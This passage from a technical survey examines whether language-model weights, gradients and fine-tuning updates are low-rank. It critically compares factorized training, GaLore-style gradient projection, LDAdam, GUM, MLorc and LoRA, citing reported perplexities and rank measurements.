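They also trained 39 factorized models of 47 million to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best size for each compute budget C. The best size grew as C^0.479, compared with C^0.49 in an earlier scaling law for dense models. From this small difference, they estimated that factorized models could reduce the compute needed to run a model by up to 50% at current training budgets of about 10²⁶ operations. That estimate is unreliable because it assumes that the two laws have the same constant factor, which makes the result depend on the unit of compute. The estimated reduction is 48% if C is measured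 in single operations and 24% if it is measured in quadrillions of operations. The estimate also extrapolates to a budget nearly three million times larger than the largest they tested.

### Adding what low rank leaves out

Some methods keep the factors but add a component that low rank excludes. SLTrain adds a sparse matrix S, most of whose entries are zero:

W = BA + S

*SLTrain* chooses the sparse matrix's nonzero positions at random before training, usually 3% of all entries, then trains only the values at those positions. It proves that the sum of the sparse and low-rank matrices almost always has full rank if the share of nonzero entries is at least on the order of ln(n)/n, where n is the matrix width. This is about 0.4% for a width of 2,048. Exact full rank is a weak property, so the theorem alone does not explain why the method helps.

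A more informative test started with a trained dense model that had 60 million parameters and a perplexity of 34.06. Truncating its matrices to rank 128 raised the perplexity to 36,633. Adding back a random 3% of the entries in the difference between the original and truncated matrices lowered it only to 29,121. Keeping the truncated matrices fixed and training the values at random positions instead lowered it to 51.98. Training the positions where the difference was largest gave a slightly worse 53.75. The truncated matrices could therefore support a far better model when combined with trained entries, and the positions of those entries hardly mattered.

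*CoLA* (2025) puts a nonlinear function φ between the factors, so a layer computes Bφ(Ax) instead of BAx. The paper reports about the same quality as dense training with half the compute, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The layer's output still depends on only r directions of its input and lies in an r-dimensional space. But the layer no longer multiplies its input by a single matrix, so this result does not show that an ordinary weight matrix can be low-rank.

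LOST combines both ideas. It takes the SVD of a random starting matrix and builds the two factors from the r strongest directions, with a nonlinear function between them. It then uses the remaining directions to select about 1% of the matrix's columns and trains those columns in full. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the two parts.

Li and colleagues compared these methods at equal tokens. The rank was between a quarter and a third of the model's width.

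| Method | Parameters at 1B scale | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,339M | 34.06 | 24.36 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
| LORO (factors only) | 609M | 33.87 | 24.78 | 19.66 | 15.53 |
| CoLA | 609M | 34.10 | 25.61 | 19.75 | 15.76 |
| SLTrain, 3% sparse | 646M | 34.15 | 26.04 | 19.42 | 16.14 |
| LOST | 609M | 32.25 | 24.05 | 18.95 | 15.02 |

With 10% of entries nonzero instead of 3%, SLTrain's perplexity improved to 18.72 at the 350M scale and 15.59 at 1B, about the same as dense training. At the 1B scale, this version had 730 million parameters.

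LOST is the only method here that clearly beats the dense model at more than one size, but Li and colleagues copied the dense results from the earlier papers and did not tune their own dense baseline for these sizes. Glentis and colleagues found that dense training performs best when it is tuned. The evidence that factorized models come close to dense ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can beat them.

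The comparison between LORO and the other methods also suggests that the additions are not essential. Li and colleagues found that the sparse part of LOST has a modest effect when the total number of parameters stays fixed. Removing the sparse part raised perplexity from 24.01 to 24.74 at the 130M scale, and removing the nonlinear function raised it to 24.83. Using 30% of the columns as sparse components, with a lower rank to keep the parameter total fixed, gave a perplexity of 27.61.

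Better optimization can also be combined with a nonlinear function. At the 94M scale, Janson and colleagues found that training CoLA with Spectron lowered its perplexity from 24.21 to 19.95. Their dense model with 134M parameters had a perplexity of about 21.5 (a loss of 3.070).

Evidence above 1 billion parameters is much weaker. SLTrain's 7-billion-parameter run used only 1.4 billion tokens and had no dense baseline. Its perplexity was 27.59, against 26.87 for GaLore. LOST had a poor dense baseline at the same size, because the dense run used half the batch size and its loss jumped at around 12,000 steps. After 40,000 steps, LOST reached a perplexity of 16.48, against 20.05 for the dense model. Among these studies, Wei and colleagues made the largest comparison with a dense model trained for as long as a scaling law recommends, but it was at 1.3 billion parameters and they factorized only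 the MLP.

### Falling stable rank can precede a training failure

Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *MSign* that a falling stable rank during ordinary training can precede a collapse. So even if good weights can have limited rank, a fall in stable rank doesn't necessarily mean that the model is finding a simpler solution. In a 5-million-parameter model, the stable rank of the early layers dropped sharply at around step 20,000. The gradients then exploded, and training failed.

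The connection follows partly from the definition of stable rank. If a matrix keeps the same Frobenius norm while its stable rank falls from 100 to 4, its largest singular value grows fivefold, so the layer can amplify small changes in its input more strongly.

Whether this amplification builds up over many layers depends on how closely the directions they amplify line up. Suppose every layer can amplify some small change by at least a factor of M. Let a be the alignment between the direction that one layer amplifies most and the corresponding direction in the next, where 1 means they coincide. Ren and colleagues prove that L layers together can amplify a change by at least (aM)^L/a. With M = 2, a = 0.6 and 24 layers, this lower bound is about 132. In the failing model, alignment rose as stable rank fell.

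MSign, a proposed remedy for training failures, periodically makes all the nonzero singular values of a matrix equal and then rescales the matrix to its previous energy. In tests on four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters, ordinary AdamW training failed on all four, while training with MSign every 100 steps remained stable. On the two smallest models, applying MSign to only the attention matrices was enough to prevent failure, but applying it to only the MLP matrices was not.

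These experiments are evidence that the concentrated spectrum contributes to failure, but they don't show that low stable rank itself is the cause. MSign keeps the energy constant, so raising the stable rank also lowers the largest singular value, the same quantity that becomes too large in the steps of factorized training. Ren and colleagues claim only that their mechanism is sufficient for failure.

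Factorization limits a matrix's rank, which is also different from giving it a low stable rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank 1,024 with equal nonzero singular values has a stable rank of 1,024, about the same as a full-rank random matrix of that size.

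## Are the gradients low-rank?

A language model's gradients have a few strong directions and many weak ones, so they are only partly low-rank. In a model with 1 billion parameters, 128 directions hold about 70% of the energy of a weight matrix's gradient, but most of those directions change with the text used to compute the gradient. Methods that restrict the gradient to a small subspace can still train a model well if they keep changing the subspace.

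### One rank-1 piece per token

Suppose a layer turns a token's vector x into y = Wx, and let δ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to y. A small increase in the weight in row i and column j raises yᵢ by that increase times xⱼ, so the derivative for that weight is δᵢxⱼ. The gradient from one token is therefore the matrix δxᵀ, whose rank is 1. For a batch of N tokens, the pieces add up:

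G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_N x_Nᵀ

The rank of G cannot exceed the number of tokens, the number of dimensions that the inputs x span, or the number that the vectors δ span. The first limit rarely matters, since eight passages of 512 tokens already contain 4,096 tokens. But G can be approximately low-rank if the inputs or the δ vectors concentrate in a few directions. For example, if all the inputs share a large common part μ, then G includes the rank-1 term (δ₁ + … + δ_N)μᵀ, which can dominate the rest unless the δ vectors cancel out.

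*GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradients become low-rank during training, but only in a weak sense. Under plain gradient descent, if a layer's inputs no longer change and span fewer than n dimensions, the stable rank of the gradient eventually falls to n/2 or less. Even an n × n matrix of pure noise would satisfy this bound, since its stable rank is about n/4.

### Does learning happen in a tiny subspace?

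In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) gave an early reason to expect low-rank gradients. They trained small image classifiers and computed the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian (the loss's matrix of second derivatives). Early in training, the gradient moved almost entirely into the span of the top k directions, where k is the number of classes, and that span changed little afterwards. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes, that is 10 directions out of many thousands.

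This does not show that the gradient of each weight matrix is low-rank, because Gur-Ari and colleagues treated all of a network's weights as one long vector. A single direction in that space can correspond to a full-rank matrix. For example, the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix has full rank, but written out as a vector it is one direction.

The subspace that holds most of the gradient may also contribute little to learning. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) kept only the part of each training step that lay in this sharp subspace, and the loss stopped falling. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same when several machines trained separately and periodically averaged their weights. According to *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026), whether a step within the sharp subspace or its complement lowers the loss depends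 on the step size.

A loss with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the loss be 50a² + ½b², with a = 0.1 and b = 1, so each weight contributes 0.5. The gradient is (10, 1), and 99% of its energy lies along a. With a learning rate of 0.02, one step moves a from 0.1 to −0.1, which leaves its contribution to the loss unchanged. The same step moves b from 1 to 0.98, so the entire decrease in the loss comes from the direction with 1% of the gradient's energy.

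### How GaLore works

GaLore uses the strong directions of the gradient to save optimizer memory, without limiting the rank of the weights. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, it works as follows:

1. Every T steps, it computes the SVD of the current gradient G and stores the r strongest output directions as the columns of an m × r matrix P.
2. At every step, it projects the gradient onto these directions. The result, R = PᵀG, has only r rows.
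3. It runs Adam on R instead of G, so both running averages and the resulting step N have only r rows.
4. It maps N back to full size and subtracts a multiple of PN from W.

Besides the weights and the gradient itself, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then needs the following storage:

| Numbers stored | Full Adam | GaLore, r = 128 | LoRA, r = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection P | none | 524,288 | none |
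| LoRA's A and B | none | none | 1,048,576 |
| Adam's averages | 33,554,432 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |
| Total | 33,554,432 | 1,572,864 | 3,145,728 |

GaLore needs 4.7% of full Adam's total here. But for pretraining, Zhao and colleagues used ranks of a quarter to half the model's width. At r = 1,024, GaLore's total for this matrix rises to 37.5% of Adam's.

Between two refreshes, every step has the form PN with the same P, so the change to W over that interval has rank at most r. But if each refresh adds 128 new directions, the total change can reach rank 4,096 after 32 intervals. That is 6,400 steps if P is refreshed every 200 steps, as Zhao and colleagues did.

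In the GaLore paper's pretraining tests, GaLore came close to full Adam. At 1 billion parameters, its perplexity was 15.64, compared with 15.56 for Adam and 19.21 for LoRA adapters on frozen random weights. At 7 billion parameters, with averages stored in 8 bits, GaLore reached 14.65 and Adam 14.61 after 19.7 billion tokens, in one untuned run each. The benchmark by Glentis and colleagues suggests that a better-tuned dense baseline would have been harder to match.

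### Are the top directions reproducible?

GaLore's refreshes make most sense if the gradient has a definite top-r subspace that drifts slowly during training. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, tested this assumption in July 2026. The test measures the distance between two r-dimensional subspaces by the angles θ between their best-matched directions:

distance = √(2r − 2(cos θ₁ + … + cos θ_r))

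The distance is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. In Pythia-160M with r = 128, the subspace moved by 0.74 of this maximum between consecutive refreshes. Thomas then compared gradients from two halves of one batch at the same training step. Their top-128 subspaces were 0.73 of the maximum distance apart, even with no training between them.

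Nearly all the apparent movement therefore comes from which text is in the batch. The disagreement is also closer to chance than it looks, because two random 128-dimensional subspaces of this model's 768-dimensional space would be only about 0.80 of the maximum distance apart. Early in training the two halves agreed somewhat better, with a distance of 0.65, so some of the movement at that stage may be real.

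Thomas estimates that about 39 of the 128 directions are reproducible. This number is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. For two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the sum averages r²/d by chance, which is 21 in this model. The table shows this chance level alongside the results of a repeat with smaller batches on several model sizes.

| Model | Width | Distance between halves | Reproducible directions | Expected by chance |
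|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.67 | 50 | 32 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.73 | 38 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.76 | 33 | 16 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 0.81 | 25 | 8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 0.80 | 25 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.83 | 21 | 4 |

Thomas concludes that the reproducible core shrinks as models grow. Most of the decline is in chance overlap, though, because the overlap exceeds chance by 17 to 19 directions at every size. If a fixed set of directions is shared and the rest are random, the counts imply about 30 shared directions in the smallest model and 18 in the largest. This correction strengthens the main conclusion, since even fewer than 39 directions are reproducible in Pythia-160M.

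The distances were similar for GPT-2-large, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, from 0.71 to 0.81, and lower for a vision transformer, at 0.53. All these models came from ordinary full-rank training, so GaLore did not cause the disagreement.

Thomas reports that during the training of Pythia-1B, the subspace moved by at least 97% of the maximum distance at each refresh. This looks too high, because by the formula above, even two random subspaces of rank 128 in that model would be only about 89% of the maximum apart. Thomas may have compared singular vectors one by one, which gives larger distances.

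#### No gap at the cutoff

The directions are unstable because the singular values around the cutoff are almost equal. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, up to about 20 directions hold half of the gradient's energy, and the singular values after them decline smoothly. The 128th is only about 0.5% larger than the 129th, and no singular value in the tail is more than about 3% larger than the next.

When two singular values are that close, a tiny change to the matrix can turn their directions by a large angle. For example, in a 2 × 2 matrix with 1.005 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing both zeros to 0.01 turns the strongest direction by 38 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same change would turn it by about half a degree.

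Averaging over more text reduces the disagreement only a little. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, 71% to 76% of the original disagreement remained when Thomas averaged 64 batches in each half. This averaging would shrink pure noise eightfold, but it shrank the weak singular values of Pythia-160M only by a factor of 2.5 to 4. The weak singular values therefore contain real gradient, spread over many directions with little in each.

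The experiment supports the claim that averaging does not make the subspace well defined at the batch sizes tested. Thomas infers that no amount of averaging would do so, but with enough text in each half, the two gradients would become nearly identical, and so would their top directions. The largest averages covered about 262,000 tokens, while large pretraining runs often use batches of more than a million.

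### Why does GaLore still train?

GaLore needs directions that hold much of the gradient's energy, but they need not be the same directions each time. Thomas found that the projection kept 67% to 73% of the energy throughout the training of Pythia-1B with r = 128. A few strong directions, which are largely the reproducible ones, account for most of this energy. Different sets of weak directions add about the same amount.

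The subspace does have to include the strong directions. A random 128-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space would keep only 6% of the energy on average. Thomas notes that earlier studies disagree about random projections. Two found them at least as good as the SVD, but *GaLore 2* (2025) kept a periodic SVD after finding that random projections degraded quality.

The energy explanation is also incomplete, because Song and colleagues showed experimentally that directions with most of the gradient's energy can contribute little to lowering the loss. *Fira* (2024) criticizes GaLore for discarding everything outside its subspace, and adds a rescaled version of the missing part back to each step. Nguyen and Nguyen (2024) keep momentum only inside the subspace and use plain gradient steps outside it. Combined with another memory-saving technique, their method matched Adam's perplexity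 on a 1-billion-parameter model with 6.8 billion tokens instead of 13.1 billion.

### What happens to Adam's averages at a refresh?

When GaLore refreshes P, it keeps Adam's stored averages, so the averages in row 5, which were computed for the old fifth direction in P, are then applied to the new one. With the default β₂ = 0.999, the average of squared gradients covers about the last 1,000 steps. If GaLore refreshes P every 160 steps, that average mixes measurements from several unrelated sets of directions.

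*LDAdam* (2024) describes an optimizer that converts the averages to the new directions. Multiplying the gradient average by P_newᵀP_old converts it exactly, except for the part outside the new subspace. The average of squares doesn't include the gradients' signs, so LDAdam can convert it only approximately, using the squared entries of the same matrix. The optimizer also saves the part of the gradient that each projection leaves out and adds it to a later step, a technique called error feedback.

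Thomas compared the two methods on Pythia-1B, trained from scratch on Wikipedia text for 40,000 steps with r = 128. The table gives the average perplexity over three runs. Setting β₂ to 0.99 shortens the memory to about 100 steps.

| Treatment of the averages | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged (GaLore) | 22.07 | 19.28 |
| Converted, with error feedback (LDAdam) | 18.73 | 16.92 |

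LDAdam at the default setting (18.7) beat GaLore at its better setting (19.3), and combining both remedies worked best. The comparison does not separate the effect of conversion from that of error feedback. Shortening the memory of ordinary AdamW, which has no refreshes, raised perplexity from 97.9 to 118.0 in a single, shorter run. This supports the idea that refreshes make the long memory a problem.

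The benefit of a shorter memory for GaLore is less certain. It disappeared in runs of 10,000 to 20,000 steps, and a matched run on different hardware did not reproduce it. Averaging P over time to make it move less did not help either. Final perplexity stayed between 21.0 and 21.4 whether the average covered one step or 10,000.

### When noise fills the subspace

GaLore can fail completely if noise is stronger than the useful part of the gradient. *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) constructs a regression problem with a 20 × 20 matrix in which the useful gradient lies in 8 directions and very strong noise lies in the other 12. With r = 12, GaLore selects the noise directions at each refresh, so it never takes a useful step. The same optimizer, Muon, solves the problem at full rank. The example is extreme, but it shows that refreshing the subspace doesn't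 guarantee that training eventually covers every direction.

Their correction, GUM, occasionally trains on what the projection leaves out. At each refresh it selects every layer with probability q. A selected layer uses the missing part, G − PPᵀG, divided by q. The other layers use the projected part, PPᵀG, divided by 1 − q. The average over this random choice is the full gradient:

(1 − q) × PPᵀG/(1 − q) + q × (G − PPᵀG)/q = G

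Only the selected layers need full-size optimizer memory. Pan and colleagues prove that GUM converges at the same rate as Muon. In the regression problem, GUM reached similar accuracy with the same memory as GaLore.

The gains on language models were smaller. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GUM scored 58.5% on GSM8K, compared with 57.4% for both GaLore and full AdamW and 56.4% for Fira. GUM used rank 128 with two full-rank layers at a time and needed slightly less memory than GaLore, which used rank 512. When they pretrained a 350-million-parameter model, average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests was 37.4% for GUM, 37.1% for AdamW, 37.0% for Fira and 36.6% for GaLore. Full Muon, the fairer comparison for GUM, reached 38.2%.

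Random projections can also give the right gradient on average. *Optimal Low-Rank Stochastic Gradient Estimation for LLM Training* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the random projections with the smallest error, which beat ordinary Gaussian projections on models of up to 100 million parameters.

### Compressing the averages instead of the gradient

In *MLorc*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that GaLore compresses the wrong matrix, because Adam's averages combine gradients from many steps and the top directions of one gradient may not approximate them well. Their method stores both averages as low-rank factors. At each step it rebuilds the full averages, adds the new gradient, updates the weights with the result, and compresses the averages again. Each update therefore uses the current gradient in full, and only the stored information about earlier gradients loses detail.

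While fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, Shen and colleagues found that the singular values of the average gradient were about as concentrated as those of the gradient, and those of the average squared gradient were more concentrated. This extra concentration need not reflect anything the model has learned, because squares are never negative. If the gradient entries were independent noise of equal strength, a long average of their squares would have nearly the same positive value in every entry, so the matrix would be close to rank 1. Low rank of this kind still makes the average easy to compress.

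They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples for each task, with rank 4 for every compressed method. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 47.7% | 22.0% | not given |
| MLorc | 47.4% | 20.7% | 44.8 GB |
| LoRA | 46.0% | 17.9% | 45.6 GB |
| LDAdam (AdamW version) | 41.9% | 18.6% | 54.6 GB |
| GaLore | 38.9% | 17.3% | 44.8 GB |

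MLorc came closest to full fine-tuning on both tasks. LDAdam used extra memory, which Shen and colleagues attribute to error feedback. This conflicts with the claim in *LDAdam* that the method's memory use matches GaLore's. Shen and colleagues did not test pretraining, where the averages may be harder to compress.

### Choosing r

Thomas found that GaLore does worse when r is set to the number of reproducible directions. In a single series of runs on Pythia-1B, perplexity was 27.9 at r = 128, 29.8 at r = 64, and higher still at lower ranks. The weak directions change from batch to batch, but together they carry useful gradient.

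Choosing r is mainly a tradeoff between memory and training time. With 130-million-parameter models, Zhao and colleagues reached a lower loss with rank 128 after 80,000 steps than with rank 512 after 20,000. For pretraining on a fixed number of tokens, the safest starting point is therefore the largest r that fits in memory. The refresh interval matters less, since values from 50 to 1,000 steps gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues recommend refreshing more often when r is small.

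Very small ranks are riskier for GaLore than for LoRA or MLorc. At rank 4, GaLore scored almost nine points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K, while at rank 512, with a different model and training set, it matched full AdamW. To check a particular rank, one can compute P from one batch and measure how much of the gradient's energy it keeps on other batches. Using the same batch for both would overstate how much P keeps, because the SVD fits that batch's noise.

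A trial on short texts can also make a low rank look better than it is. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimizers on texts of 256 to 32,000 tokens and found that those with heavily compressed averages did well on short texts but degraded sharply as the inputs became more complex. A trial should therefore use texts as long as those in the planned training run.

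## Are the changes made by supervised fine-tuning low-rank?

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example texts or answers, produces updates with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The tail holds most of the energy, so a matrix of rank 8 to 64 approximates a typical update poorly. This does not show whether a model needs the tail. Models have learned some tasks through LoRA updates of rank 1, but in one experiment, removing the weakest tenth of the directions from a finished update more than halved the model's accuracy.

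### Intrinsic dimension

The low-rank assumption grew out of experiments that limited the number of trained parameters and ignored rank. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote all the weights of a network as one long vector θ of D numbers. They started from random weights θ₀ and let training move only within a random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

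Here P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and training adjusts only the d numbers in z. They repeated the training with increasing values of d until the network performed well. The smallest d that works is an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, which they define as D minus the dimension of the set of solutions.

The estimate relies on the fact that the more dimensions the set of solutions has, the fewer a random subspace needs to intersect it. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a given plane but almost never meets a given line. In one example, a vector of 1,000 numbers has to satisfy ten conditions, each fixing the sum of 100 of the numbers. The solutions form a 990-dimensional set, so random subspaces begin to contain a solution at d = 10.

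A network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits, starting from random weights, reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training with 750 trained numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from pretrained weights instead. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, needed 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of its full accuracy on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. This count is called the intrinsic dimension, and in a model they pretrained themselves, it fell for such tasks as pretraining went on.

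The 90% criterion makes these numbers look more impressive than they are. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC match, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning reaches 91%, the target is 82%, which requires only about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering yes. Li and colleagues chose 90% because the dimension needed for 100% varied widely and could come close to D. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that such estimates depend on the optimizer as well as the chosen tolerance.

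### From a small subspace to a low-rank update

Hu and colleagues took the idea for LoRA from these results. They hypothesized that if a model can learn a task by changing few parameters, the update to each weight matrix may also have a low "intrinsic rank". This does not follow from the experiments, because each column of P spreads a random change over every weight in the model. Even with d = 1, every weight matrix changes by a multiple of a random matrix, which has full rank. The updates to RoBERTa-Large were therefore high-rank, although only 207 numbers were trained. For the model's 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the stable rank of the updates was probably not far below 256, the value for random noise.

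A small intrinsic dimension makes the hypothesis more plausible. A rank-1 change to a single 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes 2,048 numbers, about ten times as many as were enough to fine-tune the whole model. The set of low-rank updates is therefore large enough that it could easily include a solution. But this set is not a random subspace, so the parameter count doesn't guarantee that it includes one. We also can't tell from the count which of many solutions full fine-tuning will reach.

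Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning GPT-3 with LoRA at different ranks. The table gives accuracy on WikiSQL, a test of translating questions into database queries. Results on this test typically varied by about 0.5 points between runs.

| Adapted matrices | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8% | 69.6% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Query and value | 73.4% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
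| All four attention matrices | 74.1% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, so rank 1 was enough to roughly match it once LoRA adapted more than the query matrices. Because GPT-3 is so large, rank-1 adapters on its query and value matrices still contain 4.7 million trained parameters. Accuracy on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, also barely changed with rank.

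*LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* compared the directions that LoRA learned at ranks r = 8 and r = 64. The strongest direction was largely the same in both, but the others differed, and the paper suggested that these others may contain mostly noise from training. They could also differ between runs because many choices of direction work equally well, as with the weak directions of the gradient.

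These experiments show that good low-rank updates exist for two fairly easy tasks. Hu and colleagues did not measure the rank of the updates that full fine-tuning produces. They also did not expect a small r to work for every task, and gave as a counterexample a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining.

### Measuring fully fine-tuned updates

Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of ΔW directly in Llama-2-7B. They continued pretraining the model on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, with all weights trainable. At eight points during training, they used the SVD of ΔW to compute its 90% energy rank.

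After the first 250 million tokens, this number was already 10 to 100 times as large as the usual adapter ranks, and it kept rising with more training. MLP matrices had higher ranks than attention matrices, and middle layers had higher ranks than the first and last. In one query matrix, holding 90% of the energy of W took about 2,000 of 4,096 directions, compared with about 2,090 for a random matrix of the same size. The spectrum of ΔW had a similar shape to that of W.

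Biderman and colleagues point out two limits of this analysis. It covers only continued pretraining, which uses far more data than most fine-tuning, so updates from instruction data might have lower rank. And finding a high-rank solution does not rule out a low-rank one that would do the task equally well.

Altaf's measurements are relevant to the first of these limits. Altaf fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B for three passes over 10,000 instructions with answers, about 5 million tokens in total across the passes. Separate runs used the same number of tokens of Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. The ranks below are percentages of the maximum, averaged over all attention and MLP matrices.

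| Matrix | Threshold count | 90% energy rank | Stable rank | Energy in strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3% | 54.1% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 53.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Update from code | 97.5% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Update from shuffled words | 94.1% | 44.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 59.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| Noise | 99.6% | 71.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

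An energy rank of 54% corresponds to about 485 directions in a matrix of width 896, which is 30 times the rank of a rank-16 adapter. At least in this small model, a high energy rank does not require billions of training tokens.

### A few strong directions above a long tail

The instruction update has 97% of full rank by the threshold count, which is close to noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The two measures reflect different parts of the same spectrum. The strongest direction holds seven times as much of the energy as it would in noise, which lowers the stable rank. The other singular values decline slowly, so nearly all of them pass the threshold.

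The strong part of the update has more than one direction. With the strongest direction removed, the stable rank is still only 12.6% of the maximum, compared with 44.0% for noise treated the same way. The stable rank also depends on the type of matrix, at 3.2% of the maximum for query updates and 25.1% for value updates.

The update is not approximately low-rank at the usual adapter ranks by either measure. The average stable rank is 9.7% of the width, or about 87 for a matrix of width 896, so the best rank-16 approximation of such a matrix can capture at most 16/87, or 18%, of its energy.

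Part of the tail may come from Adam, which can turn a low-rank gradient into a high-rank step. Altaf did not test this explanation.

#### What the control runs show

The instruction update has a similar shape to the Wikipedia and code updates, so that shape is not specific to learning to follow instructions. In the other model Altaf trained, SmolLM2-360M, the type of data made a small but repeatable difference. The stable rank was 2.0% for Wikipedia, 2.5% for instructions and 3.4% for code, compared with 35.4% for noise. The comparison with code is imperfect because code files are long, so the same number of tokens gave fewer training steps. Matching the number of steps instead of tokens increased the difference between the code and instruction updates.

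Training on shuffled words produced the most concentrated updates in both models. In SmolLM2-360M, a single direction held 21% of the update's energy. Shuffled text contains little to learn beyond which words occur and how often, and the model predicted it poorly. Altaf suspected that the update mainly raises the probability of common tokens, but the instruction and code updates partly did this too. The result remains unexplained, but it shows that a concentrated update doesn't mean the model has learned something useful.

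The type of data affected which directions an update used more than it affected how concentrated the update was. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates. In SmolLM2-360M, these directions overlapped by 34% to 51% when the two runs used the same type of data, and by 12% to 13% when they used different types. Random directions overlapped by 2%.

#### Released models

Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count was between 91% and 99% of full rank for every pair. Stable rank was 1.6 to 9 times lower than that of noise in eleven pairs, and rounding obscures the result in the other two, which are late OLMo 2 stages. Most of these updates combine supervised fine-tuning with other kinds of post-training, or come from much longer training on code or mathematics.

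The supervised stage of OLMo 2 1B gives cleaner evidence. The update's Frobenius norm is 9.8% of the weights' norm, and its rank is 94% of full rank by the threshold count. On average, 137 singular values per matrix exceed the largest one in a random matrix of the same shape and Frobenius norm. So even the part of the update that clearly stands out from noise has a higher rank than most adapters.

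### Does the model need the tail?

A direct test is to truncate ΔW to a low rank, add the result to the pretrained weights and run the model. Experiments have produced conflicting results about how much this harms performance.

Altaf truncated the complete post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B and tested the resulting models on 300 GSM8K problems. Removing the weakest 17% of the directions, which hold 1.1% of the energy, had no measurable effect. Keeping only as many directions as each matrix's stable rank removed 59% of the energy and lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3%. The update's smaller size probably doesn't explain this drop, since shrinking the whole update by a quarter raised accuracy. But GSM8K is a weak test of this update, because the base model already scores 59.5% with its own prompt.

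Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that truncating the update did far more damage. They tested Qwen3-8B-Base, which they fine-tuned on about 100,000 worked mathematics problems, and a released 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had been trained on the outputs of a larger model. The table gives each model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, as a percentage of its score with the full update.

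| Directions kept | Qwen3-8B, supervised | DeepSeek 7B, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest one | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 12.25% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 46.75% | 23.25% |

The top rows exaggerate the importance of the tail because Cai and colleagues rescaled every truncated update to the norm of the full one. In the Qwen3 update, the strongest direction has 7.7% of the norm on average, so rescaling made it about 13 times as strong as it was in the full update. The resulting model was probably much worse than the base model, which scored 62% on this benchmark after only a twentieth of a reinforcement learning run. The low scores therefore reflect damage to existing abilities as well as the loss of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

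Rescaling cannot explain the result in the bottom row, because it changes almost nothing there. The weakest tenth of the directions would hold at most a few percent of the energy even if the update were noise, yet removing them reduced accuracy by more than half. This conflicts with Altaf's result for Qwen3-0.6B. The models, updates and tests all differ, and neither experiment isolates the cause of the conflict. Long solutions may be more sensitive because a small error early on can spoil everything after it.

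Earlier results on storing fine-tuned models are also mixed. *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (Ryu, Seo and Yoo, 2023) reported that low-rank approximations of the updates preserved performance on various tasks. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) found that simply truncating the updates to low rank hurt performance, and that storing the directions with larger singular values more precisely than the others worked better. *BitDelta* (2024) stores only the sign of each entry in the update and one scale per matrix, with little loss in performance. A matrix of signs usually has full rank, so an update can be highly compressible without being low-rank.

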